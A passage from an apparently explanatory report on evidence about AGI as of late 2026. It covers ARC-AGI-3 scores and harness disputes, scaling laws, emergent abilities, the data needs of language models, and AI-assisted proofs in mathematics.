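If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Thinking and using tools do not count as actions. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a five-level game the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. A system that matches the baseline on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions on the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15 = 75%. If it never completes the fifth level, it scores 67%.

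ARC Prize changed the baseline in April 2026, after the launch. The baseline had been the second-best player on each level, but in at least one game a lucky early choice could decide who came second. It is now the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two when their number is even. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so a very efficient performance on one level can partly make up for a poor one on another, although the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. It estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

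The new baseline is easier to beat than the old one, but still harder than "the median human" suggests, because it excludes people who got stuck on a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Scores from March to December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score in one of the two harnesses ARC Prize used, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) gives the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

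| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from the model's earlier turns. In July, OpenAI found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

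OpenAI then used two settings from its own products, one that keeps the private reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI's adapter for Astra works the same way, while the standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
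|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning before each move has little effect on Astra's performance with the adapter. It has a large effect in the standard harness, presumably because Astra has to reconstruct information it no longer has. Low reasoning effort unexpectedly did worse than none, perhaps because Astra does more of its reasoning in the visible reply when private reasoning is off, and the harness keeps that reply.

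### Which harness is fair

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. Comparing 62.7% with 7.8% instead shows how much the models improved between July and September, which is still a huge increase.

The adapter gives the better comparison with people, because the human players in San Francisco could remember their earlier thinking from one move to the next. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. That seems too strict as a test of learning, since many people would probably also fail if they had to rely on notes alone.

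The standard harness is useful for comparing different companies' models because it gives every model the same interface. On it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But a common interface can favour some models. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so deleting that reasoning may lower their scores more.

An adapter could also give a model help it should not have. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. He rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, because scores obtained with them partly measure their builders' intelligence.

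In ARC Prize's early trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game without a harness and 97.1% with one. Researchers at Duke University had developed the harness on a few of the public games. In another game, the model scored 0% both with and without it. The harness had given the model a strategy that worked for some games and didn't help with others.

Models with specialized harnesses soon reached very high scores on the public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, a 2026 paper, reports that Nvidia's agent software raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. If a game scored below 80%, the team replayed it with a second model and kept the better result, which raises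 the total score.

None of these scores is good evidence of performance on unfamiliar games, because the builders could study the public games in advance. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. But the results suggest that the models of early and mid-2026 were more capable than their official scores implied. Some of their failures came from poor memory management or from not testing their ideas, and better software could correct both.

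### The 2026 contest

Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use Astra or any other commercial model. Developers may prepare for the format, but the final ranking uses hidden tasks. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private version 2 puzzles, up from the previous year's 24.03%, and three other teams also passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the version 3 contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that version went unclaimed.

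Tufa Labs had already won a milestone prize in June. ARC Prize described its entry at the time as a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that this entry scored 1.21% on the hidden games. Faisal attributes the progress of 2026 to symbolic reasoning, which means working with explicit rules or programs, and to methods that adapt to each task during the test.

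*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top-ranked system. For the puzzles, several copies of a language model independently write programs that turn the example inputs into the example outputs. The system then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the games, the model tries a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful code, and consults them when its context window fills up. The system scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the leaderboards that teams see during the contest.

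Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, so anything the model learned about a game had to be in its context or its files. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this kind of note-taking as a workaround for missing memory, but it was enough for the model to learn a new game.

The contest also shows that a specialized system can score well. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on version 2. That is higher than the winning score of 2025, yet nobody would call the network generally intelligent. A high score from a system built for these puzzles is therefore much weaker evidence of general intelligence than the same score from a model built for general use.

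### The failed prediction about efficiency

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because an AI that completed a game might still need far more exploration than a person. The best entries in a 2025 preview contest fitted this expectation. They tried as many actions as possible to find one that worked, and the winner scored 12.58%.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that its hypothesis did not hold for the leading models. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood a game's mechanics plays about as efficiently as people, or better.

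This result deserves more weight than an ordinary high score because the people who designed the games and the scoring rule expected AI to be inefficient, and they squared the efficiency term to penalize wasteful play heavily. It also counts against the technical report's claim that AI systems reason well only in fields where they have extensive knowledge, since ARC Prize designed the games so that such knowledge would not help.

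While playing, Astra wrote compact notes in its own notation, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to change the lengths of two mechanisms. ARC Prize also ran it in a harness where it could write code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for the guards' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 had lacked this kind of explicit, tested model in the spring. Human players had no code interpreter, so Astra's results in that harness are not comparable with theirs.

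Sceptics can still object that the score counts only actions, while Chollet's definition also accounts for prior knowledge. A model trained on thousands of invented games in the same style would need few actions in the real ones, and its score would reflect practice rather than efficiency. ARC Prize tried to prevent this by giving the private games mechanics that mostly do not appear in the public ones. Many people also bring years of video game experience to the games. To measure how much practice helps, researchers could train one copy of a model on invented games and another on ordinary text, and compare how many actions each needs.

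The score also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid human participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra learned from fewer actions than people did but cost about 27 times as much per game.

### Whether a perfect score is evidence of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike much of the real world, have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect). ARC Prize had already said at launch, before Astra's result, that a top score would not prove AGI.

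The position is coherent because failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose an AGI has a 98% chance of passing and a system without general intelligence has a 50% chance. A pass then favours AGI by a likelihood ratio of about 2, while a failure counts against it by a ratio of 25.

But the 50% is hard to reconcile with what ARC Prize expected before the launch. If it thought that systems without general intelligence would remain inefficient, it should have given them a much lower chance of passing, perhaps 10%. A pass would then multiply the odds of AGI by almost ten. When it published its human data, with the best models still under 1%, ARC Prize wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Anyone who took the low scores as such strong evidence against AGI should also take the high scores as considerable evidence for it, unless they have since learned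 that systems can pass without general intelligence. The contest gives some reason to think so, though its winning entry on the games, a specialized system, scored well below Astra with the adapter.

ARC Prize is right that the games leave out much of what people learn to do. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, so even a perfect score would not show whether a system can keep getting better at a job for months. The importance of the games' deterministic rules is less clear. Researchers could test this by making a key sometimes fail or changing the goal halfway through, then comparing Astra with new players. If Astra kept its lead, determinism would not be a good reason to discount its score.

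ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. Invention and self-improvement will be harder to score than games with a definite end, and harder to compare with what ordinary people can do. Every puzzle in version 2 and every game in version 3 had to be solvable by at least two members of the public. If ARC Prize drops that requirement, a system could fail ARC-AGI-4 and still do as well as most people would.

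## What scaling curves and data requirements show

A language model that learns an unfamiliar game in a few minutes has already been trained on trillions of words. Researchers study what a model gains from this much text and why it needs so much more than a person does.

### The 2022 scaling law

Developers measure a model's prediction error as its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". From the first three words, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. The loss is 1.61 if the model gave "chocolate" a 20% chance and 0.69 if it gave 50%. The model's overall loss, also called its log-perplexity, is the average over a large sample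 of text that it has not trained on.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to a model's size, training data or computation. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
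- E = 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A = 406.4 and a = 0.34 determine how much loss comes from the network's limited size.
- B = 410.7 and b = 0.28 determine how much comes from the limited amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model that needed about as much computation to train as the older Gopher but had a quarter of the weights and read over four times as much text. Putting the numbers into the formula gives these predictions:

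| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the weights and text | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The model in the last row needs a hundred times Chinchilla's computation to lower the loss by 0.12. The returns diminish steadily, and halving the part of the loss that comes from data takes about twelve times as much text.

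The fitted values depend on the text and the fitting method, so we cannot read E as a limit on intelligence. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of web text and got an E of about 1.87, with both exponents at 0.35. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) extrapolated the formula from small training runs to larger ones and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew.

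### What a lower loss leaves open

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that most of a model's abilities come from prediction. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes the techniques that developers use as ways of harnessing the intelligence of a well-trained predictor. Prediction is equivalent to compression, since a program can give shorter codes to the words it predicts are likely. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the average benchmark scores of publicly available models rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed text.

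But the loss is an average over all tokens, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation. If a model learns to do these calculations, and the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 90%, its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5. Its average loss falls by only 0.00045, which is less than a hundredth of the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Slightly better predictions of commas could lower the average loss by the same amount.

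Chinchilla's exam results also show that the average is a poor guide to particular skills. On multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and a test of moral scenarios. Hoffmann and colleagues could not have used their formula to predict which four subjects these would be.

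Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast has the same weakness, because it does not name the abilities.

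### Sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. They asked whether further scaling might produce more such abilities. If it does, the failure of every current model at a task is only weak evidence that the next one will fail too.

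Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps in test scores as models grow were a "mirage" caused by how researchers scored the tests. If a problem takes 30 steps, every step must be right, and mistakes on different steps are independent, then a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the whole problem about 4% of the time. Raising the accuracy on each step to 99% raises that to about 74%.

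| Accuracy on each step | Average loss per step | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 97% |

Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, errors are independent, and any uncorrected mistake makes the final answer wrong. Raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% then raises the share of correct final answers from about 4% to 74%. A researcher who grades only final answers sees almost no success until per-step accuracy reaches 90%, and then a steep rise, while one who grades each step sees steady improvement. The steep rise can happen without a new mechanism, but it could also happen because the model learns to check its work, since catching and correcting nine out of ten mistakes also raises per-step accuracy from 90% to 99%.

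This explains why many curves look sudden, but the jump in the last column still matters to anyone who needs the whole problem solved. The jump is also still hard to forecast, because a forecaster would need to know how many steps the problem takes and how accurate a future model will be on each of them.

Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases where researchers trained the same network several times from different random weights. Nearly every run either acquired the ability or failed to, although the average over many runs rose gradually. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a task that, at a given difficulty, a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however researchers score it. The task is artificial, so it shows that real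 thresholds are possible but not how common they are in language models.

The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where one degree always represents the same difference in temperature. One more point on a benchmark may represent a small improvement at one end of the scale and a large one at the other. Because of this, and because a narrow skill can appear suddenly while a general one can develop slowly, we can't infer general intelligence from the shape of a curve.

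### General ability or wider coverage

Optimists about scaling argue that a single network that has to predict text on every subject must eventually learn methods that work across subjects. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google suggested to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, and that mastering it lets a system develop broader abilities. Musser notes that people can lose their language to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, so their other abilities don't depend on language in this way. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

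Sceptics think that scaling mainly widens the range of tasks a model has effectively practised. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde supports this view with results from the ARC puzzles. Models did badly on version 1 until developers trained them to reason, then did badly again when version 2 appeared. mvakde argues that if the models had learned to reason in general, their success on the first version should have carried over to the second. Networks without the additional training still scored in single digits on version 2, and mvakde takes this as a sign that the later gains came mostly from practice on artificial puzzles.

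The drop between versions is weaker evidence than it seems, because version 2 was also harder for people, who needed about ten times as long per puzzle. A system with a general but modest ability to reason would have done worse on it too.

A better test compares how successive models score on each new kind of task before any developer can prepare for it. If scaling produces general ability, these first scores should rise over time relative to human scores. If it produces coverage, they should stay low until developers have had time to train for the format. The best first score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was 0.5% in March 2026, which is consistent with coverage. But ARC Prize designs its tests around things that current models do badly, so first scores would be low under either account. Tests designed by people who had not checked what models do badly would be a fairer sample.

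### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of AI researchers in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. The question covered all current approaches to AI, though people often cite the result as a judgement about language models. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. About 53% were in North America.

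The AAAI survey is useful evidence of what researchers believed, but its value as evidence about AGI depends on how accurate such judgements usually are. Forecasts about AI have sometimes been too low. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best model would score 57.1% on the 57-subject exams by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, above both forecasts. However, an exam score is much easier to forecast than AGI, and the forecasters were not the people AAAI surveyed.

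### What has driven progress since the survey

Besides scaling up the models of early 2025, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, a stage of training that follows text prediction. The model writes out its reasoning on a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Developers also let models use more computation when answering, for example by writing longer chains of reasoning or making several attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, but it needs a way to recognize the correct answer.

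The 2022 formula includes neither method. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave examples of how much the formula misses, comparing OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own capability index.

| OpenAI model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
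| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 12 points below o3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found a similar pattern in 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models that predicted text equally well, index scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best scores for downloadable reasoning models overall.

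Better text prediction became important again in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss (prediction error) of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change may come partly from the measurement, since OpenAI tested the models on code and newer models train on more of it. Ivanov's results make this less likely, because they changed little when ordinary web text replaced code, but they come from other companies' models.

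Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress, which means getting a better model from the same computation, has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Chinchilla is an early example, since it beat Gopher by dividing a similar computing budget differently between weights and text. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, though the largest may have used more. This is less than Hoffmann and colleagues would have recommended in 2022 for a network with a trillion weights. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*.

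Estimates of the speed of this progress vary widely. An older study, covering 2012 to 2023, found that the computation needed to reach a given level fell about threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates an annual gain of about sixfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times. Over three years, a threefold annual gain reduces the computation needed by a factor of 27, and a sixtyfold gain reduces it by a factor of 216,000. The highest estimate concerns the computation needed to reach a level that another model has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

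Whether algorithmic progress is evidence of general intelligence depends on what the algorithms improved. By Chollet's definition, a network becomes more intelligent if a new method lets it learn any subject from less text. Generating millions of practice problems in mathematics makes it better at mathematics but may do little else. Both count as algorithmic progress in these estimates. Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of improvement by training one network with 2023 methods and another with 2026 methods on exactly the same text, then testing both on skills for which nobody had prepared practice problems.

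### Whether the surveyed prediction can still be tested

The survey asked about scaling "current approaches", which can be read in two ways. If the phrase means training larger networks to predict more text, a proper test would use the methods of early 2025 with far more computation. Companies have little reason to pay for that now that they have better methods. GPT-4.5 is a partial test. More text prediction raised its score 10 points above GPT-4o's, so scaling helped, but reinforcement learning helped more.

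If "current approaches" means neural networks trained on large amounts of data, the prediction is still testable. When the report came out, OpenAI had already released o1, which used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. On this reading, Astra and its successors would count as scaled-up versions of approaches from 2025, and the prediction's outcome would depend on whether they meet a given definition of AGI. Someone who reads the phrase more narrowly could credit any success to new ideas and say that the 76% were right about scaling alone.

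Respondents also gave no probabilities. By "unlikely", they could have meant a 20% chance or a 1% chance, and the second would be a much bigger mistake if AGI arrived. A future survey could avoid these problems by listing the permitted methods, specifying a test for AGI and asking for the probability of AGI by a certain date.

### How much text a learner needs

By common estimates, a child hears between a few million and just over ten million words a year, or roughly 100 million by early adolescence. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is ten thousand times as many. Reading that much text at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take about 7,600 years.

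The 2022 formula gives a rough estimate of how badly a language model would do with a child's amount of data. With 100 million words, limited data alone would add about 2.2 to the loss, bringing it to about 3.9 even for an infinitely large network. That is equivalent to choosing each token from 48 equally likely options, compared with 7 for Chinchilla. The calculation goes far beyond the range of the original experiments and assumes that the model reads each text only once, so it is a rough guide at best.

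Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness regards this need for so much data as evidence against general intelligence. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should also not need vast amounts of computation for the simplest query. In his view, it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. This standard is stricter than human-level ability, because a system that learned exactly as well as a person from the same amount of experience would not meet it.

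Researchers have made some progress with small datasets. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words. The best entries in the first round did better on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and basic understanding, so the results show that a network can learn much of a language from about as many words as a child encounters. They don't show that it can learn subjects such as law or physics from that amount of text.

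Other researchers have tried to solve the ARC puzzles with very little data. A network by mvakde trained for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles and solved 44% of a public set from version 1. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) reports 60.4% for a network that trained only on ARC data and adjusted its weights during the test. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu did no training before the test.

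These systems need far less data than a language model, but they can only solve puzzles. Some of their efficiency comes from knowledge their designers built in. When mvakde removed the part of the network that represents positions in three dimensions, the network's score fell from 44% to 24%. Chollet's formula counts both built-in knowledge and practice against a system.

### Evolution, schooling and learning within a session

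A common reply to Bach's argument is that a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a network starts with random weights. In this view, training on text has to provide what a child gets from both evolution and schooling, so we should compare a child with a trained model that is learning something new.

The reply has some force, but evolution cannot have supplied the same kind of information. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes. A trillion words of text take up several thousand times as much space. The genome can specify how a brain develops and learns, but it is too small to hold that much text, and it contains no English vocabulary. If evolution explains why children learn so efficiently, it did so mainly by finding a better learning method, which is what Bach thinks language models lack.

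A second reply is that children also see, hear and touch things, which gives them far more data than words do. This must help, though children who are born blind still learn to speak fluently. Models also end up knowing more facts than any person, so some of the extra text goes toward that extra knowledge. For example, a person can become a competent lawyer with far less than 7,600 years of reading, but not in the law of every country.

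Once trained, language models learn quickly within a session. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. According to Google, the model then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. More recently, Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people did. Both results are evidence against the claim that language models always need huge amounts of data to learn something new, but they do not show that less training text would have been enough to give the models this ability to learn quickly.

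### Learning after deployment

People keep much of what they learn at work, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. The AAAI report describes AI systems as unable to learn continuously and lacking an organized memory of past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Updating a model's weights after every conversation is risky because training on new material can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Such updates could also spread one customer's information to others.

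The evidence up to late 2026 mostly concerns substitutes for this kind of learning. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in the October 2025 assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. Newer systems can keep notes in files, and one of the top-ranked systems in the 2026 ARC contest recorded the rules of a game this way. Some puzzle solvers do change their weights during a test, but only to solve the puzzles they are given. These results cover minutes or hours of learning, so they are weak evidence about whether a model would be better at a job after several months.

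An employer could directly measure how much a model gains from experience. Two copies of the model would do the same unfamiliar job for three months alongside several new employees, with fresh tasks of equal difficulty each week. One copy would keep its notes or updated weights, and the other would start over every morning. The developer could not improve either copy during the trial. Suppose the new employees improve from 60% to 85% of tasks done correctly, the copy with memory improves from 70% to 88%, and the other copy stays at 70%. The 18-point difference between the copies would be the gain from experience.

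The employer should also test both copies on a related job and on skills they had before the trial. If the copy with memory also learned the related job faster, it would have acquired something more useful than a list of past answers. If it had become worse at its old skills, its learning would still be more fragile than a person's. Deleting its notes at the end would show how much of its improvement depended on them.

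## New mathematical and scientific results

A model's training text cannot contain the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Long before language models existed, people asked for evidence that machines could produce something new. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer, could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied to this objection in the paper that introduced the imitation game.

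Chen and colleagues described a stricter demand in their *Nature* comment of February 2026. They wrote that revolutionary discoveries, together with consistent superiority over leading experts, would leave "no reasonable debate" about a machine's general intelligence, though they did not think a machine had to meet this condition. The best machine results in mathematics were still fairly modest. Quattrociocchi and colleagues were unimpressed by solutions to some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, since a problem can stay open for years simply because few people work on it. They cited the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao's view that the models had mainly searched through existing techniques and recombined them.

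AI systems soon produced results on harder problems. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented solutions to ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*).

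According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff heard rumours on September 1 that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and they set an internal model to work on every prize problem still open and a few others. The company used 10,000 agents, copies of a model that can work in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The agents had a proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

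The rumours apparently began with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, with extensive help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. Tao (2026) explains that they extended an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who construct a flow in steps. Each step adds a small, rapidly varying correction, which the existing flow amplifies until it dominates, just in time for the next step.

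Buckmaster learned that OpenAI's team was using a similar approach and asked whether its model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions. OpenAI denies having seen their work and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts could not have influenced the model, as Live Science reported in September. The answer affects both who deserves credit and how much the model contributed. Even a rumour that somebody has solved a problem helps, because it shows that the problem is worth running 10,000 agents on. A hint about the method would help much more, and the model's own contribution would then be smaller.

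Buckmaster and Alpöge later proved that a flow can break down without an outside force, again with heavy use of AI. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the strategy as one that experts had expected might work. The strategy is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact solution exists close to it.

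### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most of the broad areas of mathematics. OpenAI said that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. People chose the problems and wrote the prompts.

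One result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, in which the error is at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, ignoring smaller factors, the weaker version allows an error of about 10^14, and the full hypothesis about 10^8.

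Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call even the weaker version unprecedented. This proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computation. By the model's own description, its main contribution was to make two existing methods compatible. The complaint about recombining known techniques could still apply, but much of human mathematics also combines known methods in new ways.

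### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20, about a decade earlier than forecasters had expected. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of how the work was divided. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas that already worked together in a "toy setting", and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

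The proof is based on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which relies on a property called multiplicity that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. As an example of Claude's contribution, Alpöge says it suggested using √X links for a problem involving numbers up to X, or a hundred million links for X = 10^16. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16, so the proof took about six weeks and may have benefited from a rival company's model.

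The proof had 17.4 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean community verified it. Alpöge predicted that somebody would soon shorten it greatly.

### A hypothesis in biology

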